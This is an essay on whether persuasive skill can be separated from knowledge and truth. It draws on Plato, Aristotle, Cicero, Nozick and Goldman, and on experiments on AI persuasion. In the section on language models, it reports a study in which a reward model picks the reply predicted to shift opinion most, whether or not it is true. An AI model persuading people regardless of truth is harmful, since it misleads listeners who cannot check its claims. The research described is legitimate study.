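# Persuasion without knowledge: can the ability to persuade be separated from truth, and what follows for AI systems that persuade people

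## What persuading without knowledge means and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, favours or does by speaking or writing to them. Philosophers have long asked whether a speaker must know a subject to persuade people about it, and Plato's *Gorgias* contains the best-known argument that the speaker need not. The question has returned with AI chatbots, which talk fluently to very large numbers of people about subjects those people often cannot judge for themselves.

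The traditional example comes from medicine. Suppose a patient's blood pressure was high at three visits, and her doctor advises a daily tablet. That evening a neighbour, a former debating champion with no medical training, advises her not to take the tablets. He is quick and friendly, has an answer to each of her worries, and quotes many figures. She knows no medicine. If she follows his advice, something other than medical knowledge persuaded her, since he has none. Now suppose he argues for the tablets instead, because he felt like taking that side. She ends up with the right view, but his advice still didn't depend on her blood pressure.

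The doctor is a subject expert, someone who knows the subject under discussion. The neighbour is an expert persuader, someone who is skilled at persuading but need not know the subject. The patient is a non-expert, a listener who cannot check the claims from her own knowledge. One person can be both a subject expert and an expert persuader, and experiments don't always separate the two completely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They later recruited some canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They chose both groups for their record at persuading, but they also paid the debaters to research the issues beforehand, for about eight hours on average, so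 the debaters had some knowledge of the subject.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as using communication, whether rational argument, emotional appeal or appeal to authority, to change someone's beliefs without force or coercion. It reserves "manipulation" for influence that works without the person's full awareness or understanding. A definition of persuasion that also includes changes in preferences and actions fits the experiments better, because researchers often measure support for a policy or whether someone signs a petition. Both definitions apply regardless of the quality of the argument, so a doctor who changes a patient's mind by showing her her readings has persuaded her, as has a neighbour who does it with a made-up statistic.

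### Knowledge and truth-tracking

Knowledge requires more than true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a man who flips a coin and confidently believes, on no basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know it would. In an example from Plato's *Theaetetus*, a lawyer uses sophistry to persuade a jury of something that happens to be true, so the jurors have a true belief but not knowledge.

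Knowledge requires more than justified true belief, an analysis philosophers discussed for much of the twentieth century. Around 770 CE, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who see a mirage, walk towards it and find real water there under a rock. They had a reason to believe there was water, but they were right only by luck. No analysis of knowledge has won general agreement since. For questions about persuasion, a rough definition is enough: someone knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and their grounds make it no accident that they are right.

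In 1981, the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a way to make "no accident" precise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* states it, a person S knows a claim P through a method M only if S would not believe P through M if P were false. The core of the condition is written ¬P □→ ¬B(P), where B(P) means "S believes P" and the boxed arrow means "if … were true, … would be true". The condition concerns the situations where P is false that are otherwise most like the actual one, and ignores far-fetched ones.

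Suppose a doctor measures a patient's blood pressure with an inflatable cuff and concludes that it is high. Had the pressure been normal, the cuff would have shown that, and she would not have believed it was high. In Bertrand Russell's example, by contrast, someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, noon. Had it been a few minutes past noon, the clock would still have shown noon, and the person would still have believed it. Nozick paired his condition with a converse one, that in similar situations where the claim is true, the person does believe it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he spoke of belief that "tracks" the truth because of these two conditions together.

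The idea applies to claims as well as beliefs. A speaker's claim tracks the truth if the speaker would not have made it had it been false. The doctor's claim meets this test, but the neighbour's does not, even on the evening when he argues for the tablets and is right, because he would have said the same to a patient with normal readings. The test also applies to what the listener comes away believing. If the patient's pressure had been normal, an honest doctor would not have left her convinced that it was high. Her belief therefore tracks the truth because the doctor's does, even though she cannot check anything the doctor tells her.

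Most epistemologists today reject Nozick's condition as a requirement for knowledge. It has the awkward result that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he is not the handless victim of a deceiving demon, because if he were the victim, he would still believe he was not. The condition also rules nothing out in mathematics, where a true claim could not have been false. Many philosophers prefer a condition called safety, which requires, roughly, that the person could not easily have been wrong in believing the claim.

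These are good objections to a theory of knowledge. They matter much less if the condition is used only to test whether words or beliefs depend on the facts, and there it has an advantage over safety. Someone who repeats out of habit that smoking causes cancer meets a simple version of safety, because the claim could not easily have been false. But he fails this condition, because he would still say it if it were false. A test for studying persuasion should detect that his words don't depend on the facts.

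### Where persuasion and truth come apart

Facts shape what a speaker believes, that belief shapes what the speaker says, and those words shape what the listener believes. Persuasion can become separated from the truth at any of these steps.

The speaker may be ignorant, like the neighbour. Or the speaker may know the truth but be indifferent to it, making the same claims whether or not she believes them. For example, a doctor who earns a fee for each prescription might recommend tablets to all her patients, whatever their blood pressure. Her advice to a patient with high readings is correct, and she knows it, but she would have given the same advice if the readings had been normal. Lastly, the listener may be undiscriminating, so that false claims shift her beliefs as much as true ones.

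People often run these together, and an argument for one can pass for an argument for all of them. Each can occur alone:

- *Ignorance.* The neighbour sincerely believes every word he says, and he says it to a pharmacist. The pharmacist dismisses his mistakes and takes up the odd true point that she had forgotten.
- *Indifference.* The fee-earning doctor recommends tablets to the same pharmacist, who asks to see the readings and goes along only if they are high.
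- *An undiscriminating listener.* The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagined Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin tells him. Kevin says that he is moving to Brooklyn, which he knows and reports truthfully.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* recounts Lackey's case of Quinn, who believes Kevin's claim that he is moving. Critics of the view that testimony simply passes knowledge along argue that Quinn does not know about the move, since no amount of contrary evidence would have shaken him. Yet his belief seems to pass Nozick's test. If Kevin had not been moving, he would not have said that he was, and Quinn would not have believed it. An undiscriminating listener's beliefs can therefore track the truth as long as the speaker's claims do, but she has no protection when the speaker changes.

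Another of Lackey's characters shows that a speaker who lacks knowledge can still make claims that track the truth. Stella is a creationist who teaches biology. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, as her textbooks state, but she does not believe it and therefore does not know it. Lackey argues that her pupils can still come to know it. If palaeontologists had found otherwise, the textbooks would presumably have differed, and so would the lesson. Showing that a speaker's claims do not depend on the facts therefore requires examining where the claims came from, as well as whether the speaker has knowledge.

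### Language models

That last question is the natural one to ask of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Its first and largest round of training, pre-training, produces a model that continues text and is not much use in conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which a model at this stage continued a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then went on to a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves. A prompt is the input the model receives, such as a user's question or a developer's instruction to argue for a policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one form of post-training, people judge which replies they prefer, and developers train a second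 model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model towards replies that get high predicted scores.

Developers can train a reward model to predict persuasion instead of approval. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn a language model wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted shift, whether or not it was true. Developers can also reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, but few conversations about politics or health can be checked this way.

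Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes or knows anything, but the tracking test for claims can be applied either way. The test is whether the model would still have produced a sentence if the facts had been different, and it applies equally to a thermometer's reading. Indifference to truth is harder to establish, because it requires some stand-in for what the model takes to be true.

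### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

Most experiments on AI persuasion share a design. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes the conventional design as a single, open conversation with an AI assistant inside a survey. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants first rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups. Participants in the treatment group exchanged messages for two to ten turns with a language model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions again.

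The persuasive effect is the average opinion in the treatment group after the conversation minus the average in a control group, in percentage points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the control group also chatted with an AI model, but about a neutral, non-political topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. Subtracting the control group's average then removes the other effects on people's answers that both groups share, such as the effect of hearing the question twice.

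Suppose 1,500 adults rate the true statement that blood pressure tablets lower the risk of a stroke. A persuader argues for the statement with 500 of them and against it with another 500, while the remaining 500 chat about gardening.

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argues the true side | 50 | 62 |
| Persuader argues the false side | 50 | 46 |
| Control | 50 | 52 |

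Arguing the true side has a persuasive effect of 62 − 52 = 10 points. Arguing the false side has an effect of 52 − 46 = 6 points, counted in the direction of the argument. The truth advantage is the effect of arguing for true claims minus the effect of arguing for false ones, here 10 − 6 = 4 points. Without the control group, comparing a rise of 12 with a fall of 4 would give an advantage of 8, half of which comes from drift towards the truth that happened without any persuasion.

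A truth advantage is also harder to measure precisely than a persuasive effect, because it combines three averages and counts the control group twice. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points. The 95% margin of error is then about 3 points for each persuasive effect but more than 5 for the truth advantage, so an advantage of 4 could easily be chance. Researchers narrow the margin by adjusting for each person's first answer. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the margin for the truth advantage shrinks to about 3 points, and the range around an advantage of 4 just excludes zero.

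Listeners' starting beliefs also affect the result. If everyone had started at 90, the true side could have gained at most 10 points and the false side up to 90, so even quite discerning listeners might show no truth advantage. For one of their 2025 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate initial support to avoid this problem.

"Percentage points" can also mean different things. For one outcome in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a point is one more petition signature per hundred people. In a donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a point is one penny of a one-pound bonus. Other researchers report effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 6 points if the standard deviation of the answers is 20 points, and 9 points if it is 30.

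In the usual study design, researchers choose which side the persuader takes, so the persuader's conclusion cannot depend on the truth, however much the persuader knows. Many of the questions are also about policy, where there may be no agreed fact against which to check a conclusion. A persuasive effect on such a question measures the persuader's skill at shifting people's views but does not measure whether those views moved closer to the truth.

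A truth advantage comes closer, but it does not separate the listener's judgment from the persuader's performance. The four-point advantage in the example might have arisen because the patients sensed something wrong with the false case. It might equally have arisen because the persuader argued that case badly, either because good material was scarce or because a language model hedged when told to defend something false. If an audience could not tell true claims from false ones, the truth advantage would be zero only if both sides were argued equally well.

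## Plato's argument that a speaker can out-persuade a doctor, and the ancient replies

Plato's *Gorgias*, written in the early fourth century BC, is named after Gorgias of Leontini, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, the art of persuading people by speeches. In W. R. M. Lamb's translation (1925), Gorgias tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused to take medicine or to let the surgeon cut or burn them. When the doctor could not persuade them, Gorgias did, using only rhetoric. He predicts that if an orator and a doctor went to any city and competed before its assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would choose the orator.

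Socrates gets Gorgias to agree to a short argument, which Plato sets out as a string of questions and answers:

1. On matters of health, the orator is more convincing than the doctor.
2. He is more convincing before a crowd.
3. A crowd here means people who do not know the subject, since the orator would not out-persuade a doctor before people who know medicine.
4. The orator is not a doctor, so he does not know what the doctor knows.
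5. Therefore, among people who do not know, someone who does not know is more convincing than someone who does.

Socrates extends the result to every other art. According to him, the orator need not learn the truth about anything, only some device that makes him appear to the ignorant to know better than the experts. Gorgias is delighted and asks whether it isn't a great convenience to match the professionals by learning a single art. Socrates postpones that question and asks whether an orator must know right from wrong, and Gorgias contradicts himself on that point. No one in the dialogue later disputes what Gorgias agreed to about the doctor.

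### How well the steps hold up

The conclusion follows if the earlier steps are true. Of these, the least supported is the claim that the orator is more convincing than the doctor. Socrates never endorses it; he says only what follows "supposing" it is so. Gorgias's prediction about the assembly is an untested boast, and Socrates had already remarked that a city choosing doctors or shipbuilders looks for the most skilled. Gorgias had answered that Athens owed its dockyards and walls to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians, not builders. But whether to build a wall is a question about war and money, which a builder has no special claim to answer, so the example doesn't show that Pericles could have out-argued a builder on a technical question such as how deep to dig the foundations.

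Gorgias's success depended on his listeners' ignorance of medicine more than on the size of his audience, since patients listened to him one at a time. Jamie Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, points out that Gorgias and Socrates take "in a crowd" to imply "among those who don't have knowledge", and that Socrates' position allows in principle for a speech to a large crowd of experts. Size still has an indirect effect, because nobody has time to teach a subject to a court or an assembly, so people who arrive ignorant of medicine will still be ignorant of it when they vote.

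Even so, few people are ignorant of everything relevant. A citizen who knows no medicine may know which of the two candidates treated her sister and whether her sister lived. Socrates treats knowledge as all or nothing at this step, but the orator's advantage presumably shrinks as listeners have more of this kind of evidence.

The historical Gorgias seems to have held a similar view of where speech gets its power. In his *Encomium of Helen*, a showpiece defending Helen of Troy, he compares the effect of speech on the soul to that of drugs on the body. He adds that speech would not have this power if people remembered the whole past, understood the present and foresaw the future. Because they can't, he says, they rely on opinion, which is unreliable.

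In his *Defence of Palamedes*, Gorgias is much less confident about what a speaker can do. Palamedes, a Greek hero whom Odysseus has falsely accused of treason, asks whether Odysseus speaks from knowledge or from opinion. If Odysseus knows, he should say when and where he saw the crime. Listeners could usefully ask any persuader the same question. But Palamedes also admits that words cannot make the truth about past deeds plain to his judges, and he asks them to take more time. In the myth, the judges can't check what he tells them, and they condemn him even though he knows he is innocent and argues with great skill.

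### Borrowed and possessed knowledge

Plato also infers too quickly that a speaker who is not a doctor lacks knowledge. He mentions that Gorgias's brother Herodicus was a doctor. Herodicus and his colleagues had examined the patients and decided on the medicine or the operation, and Gorgias urged the patients to accept it. Gorgias hadn't studied medicine, but his conclusion came from people who had.

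A speaker possesses knowledge of a subject if he can work out the answer himself and could tell if it were wrong. He borrows knowledge if he takes the answer from someone who can. Borrowed knowledge may be enough to make a speaker's claims depend on the truth, as when a creationist teaches evolution from textbooks. Suppose a patient's neighbour, a debating champion, asks her doctor about her blood pressure and then uses all his charm to persuade her to take her tablets. His advice then depends on the patient's blood pressure readings.

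He is still in a weaker position than the doctor. If her blood pressure later falls and the doctor stops the tablets, he will keep recommending them until somebody tells him. If she asks whether they are safe with her other medicines, he has to ask the doctor or make something up.

Gorgias's story therefore does not fully support Socrates' conclusion. It is good evidence that medical knowledge alone may fail to persuade a patient, and that someone without medical training can supply what is missing. But the orator and the doctor wanted the same thing, and the patients may have been swayed by the doctor's authority and the orator's encouragement together. The story is not evidence that the orator would have won if he had argued against the doctor.

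Gorgias could answer that talking a frightened man into letting a surgeon burn him must be harder than talking him out of it, so an orator who can do the first could surely do the second. This is plausible, but the two cases differ in more than difficulty. When Gorgias argued for the operation, he could point to the illness, the doctor's experience and the chance of recovery. If he had argued against it, the patient's fear would have helped him, but the doctor would have been in the room to contradict him.

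Socrates makes a further slip when he extends the result to all the arts. He moves from an orator who is more convincing than the experts to one who appears to know more than they do. The patients who took their medicine need not have thought that Gorgias knew more about medicine than Herodicus. He may just have given them courage. But in the imagined contest for the post of physician, the assembly would have to mistake an orator for a better doctor, and Gorgias gives no example of that happening.

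This leaves a more modest claim, that a speaker without medical knowledge can be more convincing than a doctor to people who also lack it, at least when he argues for what the doctor recommends. The dialogue does not settle the factual question of whether he can also win when he argues against it.

The Roman statesman Cicero, the leading orator of his day, turned borrowing from experts into a general method. Lucius Crassus, the main speaker in Cicero's dialogue *De Oratore* (55 BC), says he read the *Gorgias* in Athens and disagreed with it, though he thought Plato's ridicule of orators showed him to be an eminent orator himself. Crassus argues that if his young friend Sulpicius has to speak about war, Sulpicius will first question the general Gaius Marius, and will then speak so well that Marius will think Sulpicius understands the subject better than Marius does. This goes beyond Gorgias's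 claim, because Marius is an expert and Gorgias claimed only that orators were more persuasive than experts before an ignorant audience.

Crassus, however, thinks the orator must still learn the subject. He quotes a saying of Socrates that everyone is eloquent enough about what he understands, and calls it plausible but untrue. He thinks it nearer the truth to say that nobody can be eloquent about what he does not understand, and that someone who understands a subject perfectly may still be unable to express it. On this view, the "convenience" that pleased Gorgias is much smaller than he thought, because an orator who skips the years of training must still learn each case from someone who has had them. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the following century, similarly wrote in the *Institutio Oratoria* that an orator should at least not be ignorant of the subject on which he has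 to speak.

In one of Crassus' own examples, the orator Marcus Antonius has to speak for the shipbuilder Hermodorus about docks, and he learns the case from Hermodorus, his client. This is a problem because an advocate who learns the subject from the person he is defending may be well informed but one-sided, and his audience will find it harder to notice bias than ignorance.

### A doctor and a cook before a jury of children

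Up to this point, Socrates' argument explains the orator's success by what the audience doesn't know. Later in the dialogue he adds something about what the audience likes. Plato has him match four arts, which aim at the good of the body or the soul, with four kinds of flattery that imitate them and aim only at pleasure:

| Concerned with | Art | Flattery that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastic | Self-adornment |
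| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

Socrates says that cookery passes for medicine, and that cooks pretend to know which foods are best for the body. He says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before children, or men as foolish as children, over which of them understood good and bad food, the doctor "would starve to death".

Plato returns to the comparison near the end, imagining a cook who prosecutes a doctor before a jury of children. The cook tells them that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter medicines, whereas he himself has given them every kind of treat. Socrates asks what the doctor could reply. If he told the truth, that he did it all for their health, the jury would shout him down. Socrates expects the same to happen to him if he ever comes to trial, and Plato's first readers knew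 that an Athenian jury had condemned Socrates to death.

The children are worse off than listeners who merely lack information, because their own experience misleads them. The treatment hurts at once, but its benefit comes later, and they may never connect that benefit to the treatment. The cook can therefore persuade them without lying, by accurately describing the cutting and the bitter drinks.

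As a general account of rhetoric, though, the comparison fits badly with Gorgias's own story. He persuaded patients to accept pain for the sake of their health, which is the doctor's aim and the opposite of the cook's, so rhetoric can serve either aim. The comparison describes cases where the persuader can say whatever the audience enjoys hearing and the expert cannot.

Plato's Socrates also complains that cookery and rhetoric are mere knacks, because their practitioners cannot explain why they do what they do. Doctors, he argues, have studied the patient's nature and the reasons for their treatments. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, rejected this complaint for rhetoric. In the *Rhetoric*, he observes that some people persuade through practice and others without any training, that one can inquire why they succeed, and that such an inquiry is the work of an art. This seems right, but it does not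 answer Plato's worry about the jury, because a cook could study what persuades children as rigorously as doctors study medicine and still learn nothing about diet.

Scholars disagree about what Socrates wanted in place of the rhetoric he attacked. He speaks approvingly of a "true" rhetoric, which some readers since antiquity have taken to mean honest public speaking. Dow argues that Socrates meant his own practice of philosophical conversation and rejected all speeches to courts and assemblies, even well-intentioned ones he might give himself. If Dow is right, Socrates thought much of the problem lay in the setting, because a crowd lacks the time to learn and the chance to ask questions, however good the speaker's motives.

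### Whether misleading people requires knowing the truth

In the *Phaedrus*, probably a later dialogue, Plato has Socrates argue that an orator needs to know the truth. Phaedrus has heard that persuasion comes from what seems true, and that a speaker need only know what his audience will think just or good. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, Socrates replies with an example. Suppose neither of them knows what a horse is, but Socrates knows that Phaedrus thinks a horse is the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates then earnestly urges him to get a horse for fighting the enemy, calling the donkey a horse and praising it as a fine mount in battle and useful for carrying baggage.

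Phaedrus finds it ridiculous that Socrates might persuade him to ride a donkey to war. Socrates says it is worse when an orator who does not know good from evil persuades an equally ignorant city to do evil, and he asks what harvest the orator will reap. This is a strong argument that persuasion without knowledge is dangerous, but it gives no reason to think such persuasion would fail, since it succeeds in the donkey example.

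Socrates' next argument is more ambitious, since he tries to show that even a deceiver needs the truth. He argues roughly that people are more easily deceived about things that differ little than about things that differ a lot. A speaker who wants to lead them from one thing to its opposite should therefore move by small steps, each closely resembling the last. To choose those steps, the speaker must know accurately how things resemble and differ from one another. But nobody can judge how closely something resembles a thing he does not know. So a speaker who does not know the truth has no real art of speaking.

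The argument works for a deceiver who, as Socrates describes him, is to deceive another without being deceived himself. It doesn't cover a speaker who believes his own false claims. A herbalist might tell a patient that a plant is a food, that foods are natural, that natural things are gentle, and that a gentle remedy is safe at any dose. Each step resembles the one before, and the patient may end up poisoned. If the herbalist believes every word, Socrates would say that he has no art, but he has still misled the patient without knowing the truth at any point.

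The resemblances that persuade listeners are the ones they see, which need not be real. Later in the dialogue Socrates considers Tisias, an early teacher of rhetoric who advised speakers to aim at what seems probable. In Tisias' example, a weak but brave man has beaten and robbed a strong coward. Tisias says neither should tell the truth in court. The coward should say the weak man had help, and the weak man should ask how someone his size could have attacked someone so big. Socrates answers that the probable convinces people because it resembles the truth, so whoever knows the truth will be best at finding resemblances. That may be so, but the weak man needs to know only that juries expect small men to avoid fighting large ones.

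Even where the argument in the *Phaedrus* succeeds, it gives a persuader good reason to study his subject but no reason to be honest about it. If knowing the truth makes a speaker better at misleading, then a doctor is the person best able to deceive people about medicine. The argument also leaves out the speaker who neither knows nor cares whether what he says is true, whose talk the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit.

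### Whether the truth has an advantage of its own

Aristotle argues in the first chapter of the *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, and that people have a sufficient natural instinct for truth and usually reach it. He says orators should learn to argue both sides of a question so that they can see the facts clearly and refute an unfair opponent, but he adds that what is true and better is practically always easier to prove and to believe.

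In the terms of modern experiments, Aristotle predicts a positive truth advantage when both sides have equally good speakers. This is compatible with Gorgias's boast that an orator can out-persuade a doctor. Suppose that equally skilled speakers would shift opinion by 10 points for the true side of a medical question and by 6 for the false side. If the orator is twice as effective as the doctor, he gains 12 points for the false side and beats the doctor's 10, despite the truth advantage.

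Aristotle knew that the truth sometimes loses. In W. Rhys Roberts's translation, he says that if judges decide wrongly, the speakers who had the truth on their side must have argued badly and are to blame. In George Kennedy's translation, *On Rhetoric*, he says instead that the true and the just are defeated when judgments are not made in the right way. On Roberts's version, the doctor could win by learning to speak well, but Kennedy's leaves open that he would also need better judges.

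Cicero gives a real example in the trial of Publius Rutilius Rufus, whom he has Antonius call the most honest man in Rome. Rutilius refused to beg his judges for mercy or to let his advocates do much more than state the plain truth, and the court convicted him. Antonius blames the defence for arguing as if the trial were in Plato's imaginary republic, and is sure that Crassus' eloquence would have saved Rutilius. He contrasts him with Servius Galba, an unpopular man who escaped conviction by bringing children before the people and moving the crowd to tears. Antonius is an orator praising oratory, so he is hardly neutral. But the two cases fit Roberts's translation of Aristotle, since the truth lost when nobody argued for it well.

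Aristotle's claim has a deeper limit, because his orator builds arguments out of opinions the audience already holds. Aristotle admits that this is necessary because some people cannot be instructed, and even the most exact knowledge may not convince them. The facts can then help the true side only as far as they connect with something the listeners already know or can see. He also says that rhetoric deals with matters people deliberate about without an art or system to guide them, such as what a city should do, whereas medicine is an art. A patient may have no opinions that lead to the right conclusion about her blood pressure, so a doctor arguing for the truth has nothing to build on, and an invented figure sounds to her much like a real one.

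Having something at stake doesn't always help the listener either. Aristotle thought assemblies were harder to mislead than juries, because citizens in an assembly decide about their own interests while jurors decide about other people's. A personal stake may make listeners pay closer attention, but even the patient, who has more at stake than anybody, can't tell whether a figure is correct just by paying close attention.

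### Knowing the audience instead of the subject

Several of these arguments depend on a different kind of knowledge, knowledge of the audience. Socrates could recommend a donkey to Phaedrus because he knew what Phaedrus believed about ears. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says a true orator must know the different kinds of soul and the different kinds of speech, understand why a given kind of speech persuades a given kind of soul, and recognise each kind of person when he meets one. He compares someone who has learned only the tricks of style to a man who can use drugs to warm people or make them vomit, and calls himself a physician, but doesn't know whom to treat, when, or how much to give.

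Cicero's characters disagree about how much philosophy an orator needs. The philosopher Charmadas had maintained that nobody could move an audience without mastering the deepest doctrines about the mind. Antonius replies that being unable to define anger never stopped a great orator from making a judge angry. He thinks an orator needs the shrewdness to guess what his fellow citizens "think, feel, imagine, or hope", and can leave his philosophy books at his country house. Antonius is probably right on the practical question, since plenty of people are persuasive without any theory of the soul.

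A speaker who only wants to be believed can therefore largely substitute knowledge of the audience for knowledge of the subject. This works less well when the listeners know something about the subject, because the speaker must then know enough to avoid errors they would recognise. An informed opponent makes the speaker's task harder still by asking the sort of question that Palamedes put to Odysseus. Even Cicero's Antonius concedes that an orator should not be a complete novice in any subject.

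Knowing the audience does not by itself help a speaker give listeners beliefs that track the truth. The speaker may know which claims a patient will accept, but she would accept the same claims whatever her blood pressure was. For his advice to depend on her blood pressure, he must know about her condition himself or consult someone who does. Gorgias relied on his brother, a doctor. He could have used the same skills to urge the same patients to refuse the treatment, but his advice would then no longer have depended on the doctor's examination.

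## How listeners judge a speaker they cannot check

A patient who gets opposite advice from her doctor and a persuasive neighbour can try to judge the two people instead of the medicine. Plato raised the problem in another dialogue, the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether someone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its modern form in *Experts* (2001). Two apparent experts disagree, and the listener has no opinions on their subject that she trusts enough to use. Goldman asks whether she can still have good reason to believe one over the other without becoming an expert herself.

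Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a listener might have: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests in the answer, and how often each has been right before. He concludes that her situation is often daunting but not hopeless. Her prospects depend partly on how much of this evidence a fluent speaker could produce without knowing the subject.

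### What a fluent speaker can imitate

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot judge whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. A patient knows whether her father had a stroke, but not how much a particular drug lowers her own risk, and medical arguments consist largely of esoteric statements like the second. She can still watch two speakers argue. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman thinks she has some reason to suppose that the first knows more. He is warier of relying on quickness and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

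A novice often can't tell an answer from something that sounds like one. A neighbour who can invent a reply to any objection will therefore look better than a careful doctor who sometimes says "I don't know". Argument is probably the easiest of the five kinds of evidence to imitate.

Agreement among experts is harder to fake, but counting heads works only if the experts judge at least partly for themselves. Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment 90% of the time when it works and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Her recommendation is three times as likely if the treatment works, so a patient who began at even odds should now be 75% confident in it. If another doctor of the same quality looks at the evidence separately and agrees, the odds triple again, to nine to one, or 90%. A colleague who merely repeats the doctor's view adds nothing, because he would have repeated it just as readily if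 the treatment were useless. Goldman's general condition is that Y's agreement with X adds support for a hypothesis H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that opinions can add weight even when they are not independent, and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose carefully whom to follow may give others a little evidence about the person she chose. But a patient rarely knows how anyone made that choice. Her neighbour, who can't produce a second medical opinion, can still tell her that most doctors now agree with him, and she may never check.

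Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts accept. A liar can invent a degree, although a public register of doctors makes a false medical degree easy to catch. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap may reflect which drugs companies choose to study, but it is large enough to justify asking who paid. Asking about interests won't expose the neighbour, because he has nothing to gain. That is a reason to think he is sincere, but it doesn't show that he knows the subject.

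Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Novices may be unable to check a claim when an expert makes it but able to check it later. Most people in 2000 couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have some special knowledge, especially if there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of thousands and the patient recovers.

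A speaker without knowledge cannot easily fake a record like this, because the outcome doesn't depend on how well he talks. But he can keep to subjects where listeners never see the outcome. The patient can test the doctor's claim that the tablets lower blood pressure by checking her readings over a few weeks, but she can't observe whether they prevented a stroke.

### Manner and confidence

Experiments suggest that people deciding whom to believe give a lot of weight to cues that are easy to imitate. Armstrong (1980) describes the most famous of these experiments, which Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly arranged in 1973. They hired an actor who looked distinguished and sounded authoritative, introduced him as "Dr Fox" with an impressive fictitious biography, and had him lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing. He talked for an hour and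 took questions for half an hour. The lecture was full of contradictions, meaningless words and irrelevant jokes. The 55 listeners, in three sessions, were social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. They rated the lecture clear and stimulating, and none of them realised that it was nonsense.

The researchers hypothesized that a sufficiently impressive lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even if its content is meaningless (summarized in Knight, 1977, *The Dr. Fox Effect*). The study is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. No comparison group heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker, or a sound lecture from an equally lively one. And a listener may call a talk stimulating because she enjoyed it, without believing it taught her anything.

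A later experiment, whose abstract was reprinted in the magazine Discover, varied the liveliness of a lecture and the amount of content, and 207 students took a 26-item test afterwards. Students learned more from lectures with more content and from livelier ones. Their ratings of the lecturer reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull, so a lively manner also made them worse at noticing how much there was to learn.

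Peer and Babad repeated the original study with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), looking for another explanation of its results. They concluded that they could rule out "educational seduction", the idea that the actor had tricked his audience into thinking they had learned something significant. The lecture still shows that educated people can sit through ninety minutes of nonsense in an unfamiliar field without objecting, but it is poor evidence that they believed any of it.

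Confidence has a better-documented effect. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which students compared two fictional financial advisers. One adviser's stated confidence roughly matched how often he was right, while the other was overconfident. The advisers estimated the chances that each of 24 fictional stocks would rise, according to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone taught. The university reported that students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and that two thirds would rather have hired him. They thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

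Treating confidence as a sign of expertise has some basis, since people who know a subject are often more confident about it. It fails when speakers can choose how confident to sound. Not everyone does this, however. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though the difference disappeared when the situation was fairly certain.

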